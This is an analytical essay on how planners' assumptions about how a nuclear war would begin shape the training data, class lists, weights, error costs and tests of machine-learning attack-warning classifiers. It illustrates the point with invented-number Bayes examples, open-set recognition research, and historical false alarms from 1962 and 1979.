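North Korea is the usual example of a minor nuclear power that might fire a small salvo, either to stop an invasion or to end a war before losing it. The Atlantic Council's *A five pillar plan to deter strategic attacks* (2025) quotes a US Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, based on the regime's own statements, that North Korea is moving from deterrence alone towards limited nuclear use on the Korean peninsula, with the aim of "managing escalation and ending a conflict quickly". A warning system would detect a handful of launches from a small country that American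 satellites watch closely. The United States built its homeland interceptors largely to stop attacks of this size.

An accidental or unauthorised launch, caused by a fault or by a commander acting without orders, would have no national purpose. The National Academies committee observed that delegating launch authority may strengthen deterrence but also increases the risk that a subordinate will start a war. A deliberate launch could also be hard to attribute, because a missile fired from the open ocean does not reveal whose submarine launched it. In all these cases a warning system would detect one launch, or the missiles of one submarine or unit.

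The table pairs the eight attacks with the committee's classes and with events that might look like those attacks in sensor data. The committee did not match its classes to launch patterns, so the pairings of attacks with classes are interpretations.

| Opening attack | National Academies class | What sensors might confuse it with |
|---|---|---|
| Disarming first strike in peacetime | Preemptive, from hope of advantage | The same strike in a crisis |
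| Disarming first strike in a crisis | Preemptive, from fear | The same strike in peacetime |
| Short-warning strike on leaders | Preemptive | A demonstration shot, or a submarine's missile test |
| High-altitude burst | Preemptive or escalatory | A space launch |
| Demonstration shot | Escalatory | A missile test or an accidental launch |
| Regional use in a conventional war | Escalatory or catalytic | A conventional missile strike |
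| Small salvo by a minor power | Preemptive, escalatory or catalytic | A series of tests, or a conventional salvo |
| Accidental, unauthorised or unattributed launch | Accidental or unauthorised; no clear class if unattributed | A demonstration shot, or the start of a larger attack |

Five of the eight attacks would begin with one launch or a handful, so they are hard to distinguish using early tracks alone. The table omits misinformed war because it involves no attack. Such a war begins when leaders believe a false warning, so warning software could cause it, but an engineer can represent it in a training set only through examples of harmless events.

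### Surprise strike or escalating war

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Stanford researcher Herbert Lin states the common view among analysts that a nuclear conflict is much more likely to grow out of a conventional war than to start without one, although nobody can dismiss the second possibility. He cites three strategic studies in support but gives no figure for "much more likely".

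Planners reason mostly from incentives. A disarming strike has to destroy nearly all of the enemy's nuclear weapons at once, and a country with missile submarines at sea could still retaliate. In peacetime, an attacker would risk its own destruction with nothing forcing it to act. A government losing a war may already be facing disaster, so a small nuclear strike could look like a way out.

Nuclear-armed states have fought each other several times, including the Soviet Union and China in 1969 and India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2025, so the conditions for escalation do arise. None has launched a disarming strike. Because all of those conflicts ended without nuclear use, they are little help in estimating how often a conventional war would become nuclear.

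Nuño and Standley base their case for the surprise strike on its consequences. In War on the Rocks they define risk as the likelihood of an event times its impact, so a very unlikely attack can still be a large risk. To use invented numbers, if regional nuclear use were 50 times as likely as a disarming strike, but a disarming strike would do 100 times as much damage, the disarming strike would be twice as large a risk.

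The calculation is a good argument for preparing to survive a disarming strike, but it is a poor guide to scenario weights because it doesn't make the strike more likely. If an engineer filled a scenario library in proportion to risk, the model would learn that this rare attack was common. Lin's view of what to expect and Nuño and Standley's view of what to prepare for could therefore both be right.

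Nuño and Standley also say that planners script American nuclear exercises months in advance, usually around one story: political friction leads to a higher alert, extra staff arrive, the crisis worsens, and only then are missiles launched. They report that many officers on watch do not believe in a surprise strike at all, and they fear that an enemy could deliberately cause false alarms so that operators would hesitate when a real warning came. Both are insiders describing what they have observed, and they offer no survey or exercise data, but the pattern they describe would bias any training set built from exercise scripts.

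The history of surprise attacks gives these scenarios only partial support. O'Rourke, in *Strategic Military Surprise/Surprise Attack*, a review of two books from the early 1980s, wrote that a war between the superpowers would probably begin with a surprise attack. One of those books was *Surprise Attack* by the political scientist Richard Betts (1982). According to its publisher's description, the German attacks in the Second World War, Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts all followed many signals that the victims failed to act on. Most of these attacks came during tension that both sides knew about, and the victims were surprised by the moment, the place or the method. This history makes a sudden strike during a crisis more plausible, but it is much weaker evidence for one when relations are calm. The attacks were also conventional, and the countries attacked could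 not have answered with nuclear weapons, except Israel in 1973, which probably had them by then.

The two fears are also connected. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told a conference in August 2026 that one side in a regional war might mistake the other's manoeuvres for the run-up to an all-out attack and hit back much harder than anyone expected (Gulf News, *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war*). If he is right, a regional war could produce the disarming strike that its participants most feared. A scenario library that treats the two separately would leave out this escalation.

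### Where American officials put the emphasis

The first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review declared that adversaries could have no confidence in a "surprise first strike". Nuño and Standley wrote that earlier reviews had not publicly acknowledged this scenario. CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* says the review also called for more low-yield options so that adversaries would see no advantage in "limited nuclear escalation".

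By 2026 limited use had become the main theme. On 3 March Colby told a Senate committee that the second Trump administration would not write a formal posture review and that he thought the first term's declared policy was very good, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. The Pentagon began a smaller review of nuclear strategy instead. On 5 August, at Strategic Command's conference near Omaha, Colby said he feared a regional war more than a surprise mass attack, because the consequences of a large strike on the United States would deter any country able to launch one.

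The review is looking for what Colby called "rationally employable, limited options". *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) interprets this as more types of tactical nuclear weapon. NBC News reported the same day that the review would give less weight to damage limitation. That would be a considerable change, but the plans five people described to NBC were internal planning, not adopted policy, according to IntelliNews' *Pentagon drafts new nuclear strategy weighing tactical weapons against Russia, China*.

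In *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy* (2026), Colby describes the central problem as defending U.S. interests that are important, but "not existential", against nuclear-armed powers. A threat to destroy everything is hard to believe when the stakes are limited. According to Liang, Admiral Richard Correll, who leads Strategic Command, argued that more regional weapons would make adversaries less likely to consider using nuclear weapons.

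Critics mostly accept that a war could begin this way but doubt that it would stay small. Liang and Flatoff (2026) describe the new emphasis as accepting a greater risk of uncontrolled escalation in return for cheaper deterrence. Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration's tactical nuclear plans* reports that Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley asked the Pentagon on 24 November 2026 for a classified briefing and for answers by 15 December. Common Dreams' *Democratic Senators Urge Hegseth to Dump 'Tactical' Nuclear Weapons Strategy*, which covers the senators' letter sympathetically, cites Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game, as showing that limited nuclear use can lead to catastrophe. One game records the choices of only one group of players, so it gives reason for worry but is a poor basis for estimating the risk.

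Official emphasis is also weak evidence about which attack is most likely, because officials are also arguing for budgets and weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2026 recommends new air-launched and ground-launched tactical weapons, which are easiest to justify if regional war is the main danger. Public documents can also omit important subjects. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* points out that the 2026 National Defense Strategy does not mention China's nuclear forces. A team that took its scenario weights from official statements would get different weights in 1985, 2018 and 2026, although nobody had observed a nuclear attack in between.

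### Why the lists lean as they do

Planners responsible for the survival of American forces study the attack that threatens those forces most. Their reasoning is that if enough missiles, submarines and communications would survive a massive surprise attack, enough should also survive anything smaller. Preparing for too large an attack wastes money, but preparing for too small an attack may leave a government unable to retaliate. This argument is mostly sound for survival, but it does not apply to recognising an attack. A program that has learned to recognise a thousand launches as an attack may have learned nothing about what a single launch means.

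Scenarios also help to decide how many weapons to buy. The Arms Control Association argues that damage limitation has driven up American and Russian arsenals for decades. The arithmetic is simple:

warheads required = enemy targets × warheads assigned to each target

As a hypothetical example, planners who assign two warheads to each silo need 600 more warheads if an adversary builds 300 new silos. A demonstration shot over the ocean doesn't add to the number of warheads needed, so someone sizing a force has no reason to include one in a scenario. Planners probably had no reason to include one in the RISOP either, since analysts used it to study force structure.

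Force planners answer that somebody has to decide what the weapons are for, and that weapons take many years to build. *Beyond Strategic Sufficiency* (Lyons, 2026) defends principles that would make policymakers say which functions a nuclear force must perform, such as hedging against surprise, before they call it sufficient. Lyons also warns that a force capable of massive retaliation may be insufficient if it lacks credible options for regional war, so planners who think about numbers can consider more than the largest attack. The regional scenarios carry a similar bias, though, because an author who wants to show that a weapon is useful will probably choose a war in which it would be. The Atlantic Council argues that simultaneous challenges from China and Russia require both more deployed warheads and new regional weapons, and according to Liang, some analysts want tactical weapons to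 blunt a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

Planners also have to imagine an enemy, and it is easiest to imagine one who reasons as they do. O'Rourke argues that deterrence encourages this because it assumes a rational opponent who knows that an attack would be crazy. Leaders who believe in deterrence therefore tend to discount signs that the opponent is preparing to attack. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, found a related mistake in two crises. In a passage reprinted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), she wrote that Americans underestimated the risks that Japan would take in 1941 and that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would take in 1962, and that both opponents underestimated how willing the Americans were to respond.

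Treating the enemy as entirely different can be just as misleading. In *Pearl Harbor*, a study for the CIA, Northridge examined how national stereotypes and wishful thinking affect intelligence officers' views. A planner can fairly say that some model of the enemy is unavoidable, and that a rational one is less arbitrary than one based on supposed national character. Intelligence agencies also try to learn how foreign leaders see their own situation. The assessment of North Korea came from the regime's statements, although public threats may be bluffs.

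Secrecy limits the number of people who can object to a scenario. Creedon, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Trump's nuclear review*, call the Pentagon's current review "close hold", meaning officials share it with very few people. Several of them had themselves recommended a small review. By law the Pentagon must report changes in its nuclear guidance to Congress before they take effect, but Liang and Flatoff expect that its description of the changes may remain muted. Thomas Schelling, the Nobel-winning economist, saw the same problem in the failure to anticipate the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, when some of the intelligence that might have helped was too sensitive to give to the people who needed it.

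The case for secrecy is stronger here than in most areas of government. If planners published their list of expected attacks, an enemy could see which attacks were missing. An enemy who learned which attacks a classifier was trained on could look for one outside its training data. But if only a few people read the list, they may share the same professional training and career incentives, and nobody else could notice what they left out.

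Schelling described the most general of these habits in his foreword to *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter 1962), a study of the Japanese attack. American intelligence could read Japanese codes, and Washington predicted most of Japan's diplomatic moves. Schelling thought the government was expecting an attack but expected the wrong one, because officials were so busy with the "obvious" Japanese moves that they did not guard against the one Japan made.

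Schelling traced this to a tendency "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A possibility nobody has studied looks strange, so people judge it improbable and see no need to study it. In the passages that SKMurphy reprints, he called the result "a poverty of expectations" and worried that governments fix on a few dangers that are familiar but not necessarily likely. He also noted that "a fine deterrent can make a superb target". American leaders had thought the fleet at Pearl Harbor would discourage Japan, and gave too little thought to how it looked from Tokyo.

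On the morning of the Pearl Harbor attack, two privates at a radar station in Hawaii detected more than 50 aircraft 137 miles away, checked their equipment and found no fault. They reported the contact to headquarters, where someone told them it was a flight of friendly B-17 bombers. The radar had detected the attack, but someone misclassified it because a familiar explanation was available.

Schelling thought that planners should consider a wide range of contingencies, but he recognised that the planners who matter are very busy and also manage alliances, budgets and disputes between the services. He called this "the genuine dilemma of government". Nobody can study every possible attack, and a familiar danger may be familiar because it is the most likely one. Wohlstetter warned critics that, before an attack, the signs that point to it are mixed with many that point elsewhere, which she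 called noise. Afterwards people remember the signs and forget the noise, so an omission that looks foolish in hindsight may have been a sensible choice at the time.

Both sides in the dispute over how a nuclear war would most likely begin can cite Pearl Harbor, because the danger planners neglect has changed. When Schelling wrote, a sudden Soviet attack was among the most vivid dangers in American planning, and small or ambiguous attacks received less thought. By 2018, Nuño and Standley were describing watch officers who had rehearsed slow crises for so long that a sudden attack seemed strange to them.

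## How the choice of scenarios shapes what a trained model reports

A trained attack classifier works from familiar explanations, as did the person who mistook the aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor for friendly bombers. Engineers and scenario writers choose the classifier's explanations in advance, and their assumptions about the enemy can enter the model at five points: the list of classes it can report, the scenario weights, the simulated pattern within each class, the penalty for each kind of error, and the test engineers use to approve the finished model.

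The training data of nuclear warning models is unpublished, so the evidence has to come from related fields, such as recognising vehicles in radar images, and from worked examples with invented numbers.

### Three kinds of error

Suppose a country that is losing a war fires three nuclear missiles at an air base to halt an invasion. If the classifier outputs "no attack", the error is a missed attack. If it outputs "disarming first strike", the error is a misread attack, meaning a real attack reported as the wrong kind. A false alarm is a harmless event reported as an attack, such as three patches of sunlit cloud classified as "limited strike".

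Engineers often measure only whether a detector picked something up, so they count a misread attack as a success. For a national leader, a misread attack may be the worst of the three errors, because labeling a limited attack a "disarming first strike" creates pressure to launch at once. A leader who mistakes the opening of a disarming strike for a limited attack may also wait until the silos are gone.

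### A fixed list of classes

Before training starts, engineers decide which answers the classifier can give. Suppose they choose "disarming first strike", "limited regional strike" and "no attack". From the sensor data the model calculates a score for each class, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of class k = e^(score of k) / [e^(score 1) + e^(score 2) + e^(score 3)]

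The division makes the three probabilities add up to 1 whatever the event was. *An Empirical Study of Open-Set Gesture Recognition on WiFi BVP Features* (2026) points out that this makes a model distribute probability among the classes it knows even when the input belongs to none of them.

Suppose a country fires a demonstration shot over empty ocean, but the list of attack scenarios doesn't include demonstration shots. The "no attack" examples include missile tests, which also consist of one launch towards open water. The model might therefore give "no attack" a score of 4, "limited regional strike" −1 and "disarming first strike" −2. Softmax turns these scores into a probability of 99.1% for "no attack", so the model misses the attack and gives the officer on watch false reassurance.

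Scores of −10, −15 and −16 would produce the same 99.1%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Three very low scores may mean that the event fits none of the classes, but the division removes that information. The percentage measures how much better one listed class fits than the others, so it can be high even when all of them fit badly.

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues formally defined this problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). In closed-set recognition, every class that appears in testing also appeared in training. In open-set recognition, unknown classes can appear too, and the paper argues that a classifier must therefore be able to reject an input instead of always returning the most likely class. Their example is a classifier that separates dogs from birds and frogs by drawing a boundary through a space of image measurements. It labels everything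 on the dogs' side a dog, however far it lies from any dog in the training set, so it labels a raccoon a dog.

They measured the effect on photographs from 88 classes. In each run, they trained classifiers on pictures of one target class and some of the other classes, then had them find the target among pictures from all 88. All three types of classifier scored worse as the number of other classes in training fell from 30 to three. The score combines how many targets a classifier finds with how many of its reports are right. One of the three, the team's own design, confines the target class to a slab of the space instead of half of it. It produced far fewer false positives than the other two but also lost accuracy.

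More recent results show that a classifier can make these mistakes with high confidence. *Physically Consistent Risk Calibration for Open-World Alarm Filtering* (2026) describes an alarm system that senses vibrations along a fibre-optic cable and sorts them by cause, such as a vehicle, digging or walking. The classifier was 99.9% accurate on familiar causes. The researchers left drilling and climbing out of its training. It classified almost all the drilling as "vehicle", with 91% confidence on average, and almost all the climbing as "walking", with 98%. Its average confidence on familiar events was also about 98%.

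The model's confidence gave some indication of whether an event was familiar. It averaged 84.5% across all the unfamiliar events, and in a randomly chosen pair of one familiar and one unfamiliar event, the familiar one would have the higher confidence about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An operator could set a threshold and distrust anything below it, but most of the climbing events would still score above it.

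Other studies report better results in detecting inputs unlike the training data. *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (2025), a review of methods for identifying radio transmitters by their signals, warns that a closed-set classifier will accept an intruder's device as whichever legitimate device it most resembles. It also describes work in which confidence fell on unseen devices and a confidence threshold detected them. *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery* (2025) reports good separation of known from unknown objects on two datasets.

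*Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) traces models' unjustified confidence to unknown inputs whose measurements overlap with those of a known class. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) treats errors on such inputs as a neglected problem in their own right. A new attack plan would probably produce inputs of this kind, because the missiles would be known types flying normal paths, and only the purpose, the targets or the timing would be new.

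Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues apply the same reasoning to war in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control* (2021). They picture a model that has sorted past enemy behaviour into four clusters and assigns each new observation to the nearest one. If the nearest is "probable attack", the model outputs that, possibly with a likelihood calculated from the relative distances. They argue that planners' assumptions about how the enemy will fight become "cemented in the data", so the model will predict a new strategy as "something else entirely". They did not test this experimentally, but the fibre-optic results fit their argument well.

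### Scenario weights and the five-missile alert

A longer list of classes would not settle how likely each one is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much depends on that. In words, the probability that an alert is a real attack depends on how common real attacks are among alerts, and on how much more often real attacks produce this evidence than false alarms do. For an alert that shows exactly five missiles:

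P(attack | 5) = P(5 | attack) × P(attack) / [ P(5 | attack) × P(attack) + P(5 | false alarm) × P(false alarm) ]

P(attack | 5) is the probability of an attack given that the alert shows five missiles, and P(5 | attack) is the probability that the alert would show five missiles in a real attack.

Suppose that one alert in 1,000 is a real attack and that 2% of false alarms show exactly five missiles, the number in the Soviet false alarm of September 1983. Both rates are invented, and both stay fixed in this example. The planners choose only what the attacks in the training data look like.

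Suppose a warning system reports five missiles, the starting probability of an attack is 0.1%, and 2% of false alarms show exactly five missiles. If every training attack is huge, the chance of seeing exactly five missiles in an attack might be set at one in a million, and the model then puts the probability of an attack at about 0.000005%. If 20% of the training attacks are limited, with any number of missiles from one to ten equally likely, the chance of exactly five is 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. That equals the rate among false alarms, so the probability of an attack stays at 0.1%. If 90% of the training attacks are limited, the chance of five rises to 9% and the probability of an attack to about 0.45%.

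The weights matter more as evidence accumulates, though all three answers so far are below half a percent. Suppose a radar then reports five matching tracks, which happens in every real attack and in one false alarm in 1,000.

| Attacks in the training data | Chance that an attack shows five missiles | Probability of attack after the satellite alert | Probability after radar agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
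| All huge | 0.0001% | 0.000005% | 0.005% |
| 20% limited | 2% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 90% limited | 9% | 0.45% | 82% |

Given identical satellite and radar data, one set of planners' model would all but rule out an attack, while another's would rate an attack as more than four times as likely as no attack. Using two independent sensors, the usual safeguard against false alarms, doesn't remove the disagreement.

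A trained network does not apply Bayes' rule internally. But the usual training procedure rewards a model for matching the proportions in its data, so with enough examples and a flexible enough model, its output approaches the Bayes answer for the world that the training data describe. This does not hold for events outside the data. A real network trained only on huge attacks would have to extrapolate to five missiles, and its answer could be higher or lower than 0.000005%. The "one in a million" stands in for whatever the extrapolation produces.

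Another possible reply is to keep the starting probability out of the software, but the model's output would still depend on the planners' weights. Officers would judge how likely an attack is from the political situation, and the model would report only how strongly the sensor evidence favors an attack or a false alarm, as the ratio of P(5 | attack) to P(5 | false alarm). This would help, because a starting probability like one in 1,000 can only be a guess. However, the planners' weights affect P(5 | attack), so in the example the ratio is 0.00005 when every attack is huge, 1 when 20% are limited and 4.5 when 90% are.

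Engineers can also change the starting probability without intending to. Almost no alerts in a realistic training set would be attacks, so a team would probably generate as many attacks as false alarms. A model trained on equal numbers learns that half of all alerts are attacks. If limited attacks made up 20% of the library, the model would give the five-missile satellite alert a 50% probability of being an attack instead of 0.1%, unless somebody corrected the output afterwards.

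Lowering the weight on small attacks makes a model miss more of them, while raising it causes more false alarms, because harmless events also tend to involve few tracks. The weights can also make a model mistake one type of attack for another. In the made-up library of 200 scenarios described earlier, disarming strikes had a combined weight of 75% and demonstration shots 2%. Suppose that a demonstration shot always shows exactly one launch in its first minute, and that a disarming strike does so 10% of the time because its launches are badly coordinated. Multiplying each weight by the chance of seeing one launch gives 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 for disarming strikes and 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 for demonstration shots. If the model has to choose between the two, it gives a 79% probability that a single launch is the start of a disarming strike.

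### The simulated pattern within each class

Planners can choose the right classes and weights and still describe the attacks badly. In the five-missile example, suppose 90% of the training attacks are limited, but the scenario writer thinks "limited" means 20 to 40 missiles. An attack with five missiles is again almost impossible, and the probability drops back to about 0.000005%, as if every attack were huge.

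The model also needs a pattern for the "no attack" class. Suppose that half the training attacks show about 300 tracks, and that the archive of harmless events has no case with hundreds of tracks, so the model in effect treats such a case as one in a million false alarms. If real attacks are again one alert in 1,000, the model would give an alert with 300 tracks a 99.8% probability of being an attack. If a computer fault or a stray exercise recording causes one in every 1,000 false alarms to look like this, the correct figure is 33%. The missing harmless scenario thus leads to a false alarm with high stated confidence. In the fibre-optic study's simulated tests, a standard method for limiting false alarms kept them at the chosen rate for familiar harmless events, but 42 to 64% of the unfamiliar ones raised an alarm.

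Experiments with infrared sensors show how much designers determine the patterns in simulated data. In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) built 20,000 artificial infrared scenes to train programs that find drones. They used three models of drone in nearly equal numbers, placed up to three drones in a scene, and made them glow more strongly against dark backgrounds to keep them visible. They tested the programs on 3,000 real infrared images of much the same drones. The largest version of their best detector found 80% of the drones after training on the simulated scenes alone, 93% after training on 100 real images, and 95% after training on both.

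The simulated drones had roughly the right shapes but were too smooth. Real drones heat unevenly, and the team measured more than four times as much variation in edge sharpness within real drones as within simulated ones. The artificial landscapes were also more varied than real thermal images, which tend to be low in contrast. One older type of detector did better on the simulated scenes than on the 100 real images, though it did badly on both. The team ran each experiment once, so small differences between detectors mean little, but the gap between simulated and real training was consistent for the newer detectors.

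Designers of a missile simulation would have better physics and could check it against test launches, but they would have no data from a nuclear attack comparable to those 100 real images.

A simulation can also contain patterns that nobody meant to put there. Much research on recognising vehicles in radar images uses MSTAR, a collection of military vehicle images that American defence laboratories released in the late 1990s. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reviews evidence that classifiers trained on it rely heavily on the ground around the vehicle. In one experiment, removing the background cut a classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as low as the 27% it reached when the researchers hid the vehicle. In another study, accuracy was 97.2% with images showing only the vehicles, so the vehicles alone contain enough information to tell them apart.

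An attack classifier could learn a far more damaging shortcut, treating simulated records as attacks and real ones as harmless. Its harmless examples would probably be real recordings from satellites and radars, and its attacks would all be simulated. If the simulated noise differed slightly from real noise, the model could score very well by telling the two apart. It might then miss a real attack simply because the data came from real sensors. There is no public evidence that this has happened in a warning system, and engineers can reduce the risk by simulating some harmless events or inserting simulated missiles into real recordings.

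Scientists have studied the effect of wrong simulators most closely in simulation-based inference. A researcher runs a simulator many times with different settings, trains a network to work backwards from the output to the settings, and applies it to a real observation. An attack classifier similarly works backwards from missile tracks to the plan behind them. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) defines a simulator as misspecified when no settings make the distribution of its output match the distribution of the real data. Training on such a simulator can finish successfully and still give inaccurate answers, because the procedure averages its errors over simulated data, not real data.

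For a warning system, θ would stand for the enemy's possible plans. If the actual plan is not among them, more simulated records will not help, since they all come from the wrong set of plans. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) cites earlier work in which even a moderate mismatch between simulator and reality made the answers less accurate and the stated uncertainty less reliable. Kelly, Frazier and Warne (2026), in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, attribute the unreliability to the model extrapolating to real data unlike anything in its simulated training set.

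*A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) illustrates the danger with a hypothetical coastal flood simulator that engineers have adjusted to match past storms. In a rare Category 5 storm, a network trained on the simulator can confidently underestimate how high the water will rise. The review calls this a "silent failure" because nobody notices it without running separate checks. By contrast, *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) notes that older statistical methods, given enough computation, settle on the least wrong answer the model allows, which a scientist can at least interpret.

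*Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) includes a test that used 100 real measurements of how radio signals travel and a simulator the researchers knew to be wrong. A further step, which ran new simulations and compared them with the measurements, markedly improved the network's predictions. That kind of correction needs real observations of the event being simulated, and warning engineers cannot collect those before a nuclear attack.

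### The cost of each error

A probability becomes a report only after somebody decides how high it must be. The usual rule is to report an attack when the expected cost of staying silent exceeds the expected cost of raising the alarm:

p × cost of a missed attack > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

where p is the probability of an attack. If a missed attack is 500 times as costly as a false alarm, the rule reports an attack whenever p is above 1/501, or about 0.2%. In the five-missile example, before the radar data arrive, the model trained on 90% limited attacks would report an attack at 0.45%, and the model trained on 20% would stay silent at 0.1%.

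Raising the penalty for missed attacks can't fix a model that treats small attacks as practically impossible. The model trained only on huge attacks would report this small one only if a missed attack were counted as about 20 million times as bad as a false alarm, and with that setting almost every cloud would set off the system.

The choice becomes more political when the classifier has to name the kind of attack. Suppose a model gives a 30% probability to a disarming strike and 70% to a limited one. An official who worries most about losing the silos might say that mistaking a disarming strike for a limited one is ten times as bad as the reverse. The expected loss is then 0.3 × 10 = 3 for the label "limited" and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for "disarming", so the rule selects "disarming" although the model rates it less likely. An official who thinks needless escalation would be just as disastrous would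 set both losses at 10. The expected losses become 3 and 7, and the label changes to "limited".

Both officials can defend their numbers, and neither choice depends on how missiles fly. Beliefs about how a war would begin probably influence these numbers as well. Someone who has spent a career planning to survive a disarming strike will have thought a great deal about the consequences of reacting too slowly to one.

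During training, engineers can also penalise mistakes on some classes more than on others, often for purely technical reasons. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained classifiers on radar images of ten kinds of vehicle and increased the penalty for errors on classes with fewer images, so that the common vehicles would not dominate training.

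Multiplying the penalty for mistakes on a class by ten has the same effect on the training sum as including ten copies of every record in that class, so a penalty can act as a scenario weight without anyone noticing. In the library of 200 scenarios, disarming strikes have 75,000 records and demonstration shots have 2,000. Balancing the classes would make each mistake on a demonstration shot count 37.5 times as much as one on a disarming strike. It would also lower the model's probability that the single launch was a disarming strike from 79% to 9%. Balancing assumes that the two attacks are equally likely, though an engineer might regard it as a neutral step, and leaving the classes unbalanced assumes that the scenario writers happened to write the right number of each.

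### A test drawn from the same library

The ordinary method of testing a model uses the same scenarios as its training, so it does not expose bad assumptions in them. Engineers set aside some records at random, train on the rest and measure how the model does on the records it has not seen. If they set aside 20% of a library with 200 scenarios and 500 records of each, the test contains about 100 records from every scenario, and the training set contains about 400 from the same one. The model is therefore tested on new weather and launch times, but always on enemy plans it has already seen. The score does not measure how it would do on a plan missing from the library.

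Errors on low-weight scenarios also barely lower the overall score. If demonstration shots make up 2% of the test, a model that gets them all wrong can still score 98%. Scheirer and colleagues give a more extreme example, a classifier that is 99.9% accurate but nearly useless because it finds only one of 100 targets while correctly rejecting 100,000 other items. The overall score also doesn't show which errors the model makes, since a missed demonstration shot and a disarming strike misread as a regional one each count as one mistake.

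Rainey and colleagues, who work mainly in US Navy and Air Force laboratories, measured how far a network's accuracy can fall on images unlike those it was trained on. They trained 50 copies of the same network on simulated radar images, changing only the random starting values. The copies averaged 94% on simulated images from slightly steeper viewing angles than those in training, and 79% on real images of the same ten vehicles. On 114 real images from a much steeper angle, showing only two of the vehicles, they averaged 54%, and individual copies ranged from 10.5% to 95.6%. A conventional test on simulated images would have given little warning of that spread, because every copy scored at least 88% on them.

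The team needed real images to reach even 79% accuracy. When they trained on clean simulated images, accuracy on real ones was between 11% and 26%. They improved it by adding heavy random noise to the training images, and they chose the amount by testing different levels on real images. A team building an attack classifier could also add noise, but it would have no real attacks to test against when choosing how much.

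In the same study, the team tested an automatic check for unfamiliar inputs, which flagged any image whose internal representation in the network lay far from those of the training images. It flagged every image of household objects and pure noise. It was much less informative about errors on the real vehicles seen from the steep angle. One copy of the network had 96% of those images flagged and classified 81% of them correctly, while another had 88% flagged and classified 26% correctly. Because a flag showed only that an image was unusual, the team concluded that the check could not replace a measure of performance.

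Designers can also test a safeguard only on cases that fit its assumptions. The fibre-optic researchers proposed an extra filter to stop false alarms from unfamiliar harmless events, and in simulation it removed all of them while still catching 99.8% of the familiar threats. They caution that the simulated unfamiliar events were electrical spikes and diffuse disturbances, which happen to satisfy the physical assumption the filter depends on.

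## False alarms that were judged against an expected attack

No warning system has been tested on a real nuclear attack, but officers have had to judge many alarms that might have been one. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how the American system handled them. When sensors picked up something doubtful, the main command posts held a conference call. In 1979 they held 78 calls about detections that might have threatened North America, besides 1,544 routine ones. If the doubt persisted, they moved to a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The report lists four of these in 1979 and 1980. The last step, a conference that included the President, had never taken place.

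In the four alarms described here, one Soviet, one Russian and two American, people on duty compared the data with an attack they already had in mind. We can roughly infer what an attack classifier would have reported in their place if engineers had trained it on the scenarios of the day. No public record mentions such a classifier, and most of the scenarios are still secret, so these reconstructions assume it would have been trained in the usual way, on simulated attacks from the planners' library and recordings of real harmless events.

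### A missile from Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and its warning staff had good reason to watch for a launch from the island. At the height of the crisis, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a launch to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command responsible for missile warning. They said it would strike Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 in the morning, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa*.

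According to Aspects of History's *Nuclear Near Misses*, the radar system was running a test recording of a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon from the same direction. The operators took the combination for an attack, but staff soon discovered the cause. Accounts of such incidents differ, and the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation follows the political scientist Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) where they disagree.

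The recording and the satellite were more convincing together than either would have been alone. The recording showed a launch from Cuba, and the satellite was a real object in the sky that seemed to match it. That morning the operators seemed to be watching the attack the whole country feared.

A trained classifier's report would have depended on whose scenarios it was trained on. If engineers had trained it on the kind of simulated launch that the radar staff used for tests, it would very probably have reported an attack, since the recording was one of those simulations. If they had trained it on massive Soviet strikes like those in the RISOP, the American planners' hypothetical Soviet war plan, its training data would have included no lone missile heading for Tampa, and it would probably have reported "no attack". That report would have been correct in this case, but it would have missed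 a real attack if a Soviet crew in Cuba had fired one missile without orders.

### The simulated attack of 1979

On 9 November 1979 the displays at NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a mass missile attack on the United States, including more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. The same picture appeared at Strategic Air Command and in the Pentagon. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes it as unmistakably an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The attack was simulated, which is why it so closely matched the disarming first strike that American planners had spent years preparing for.

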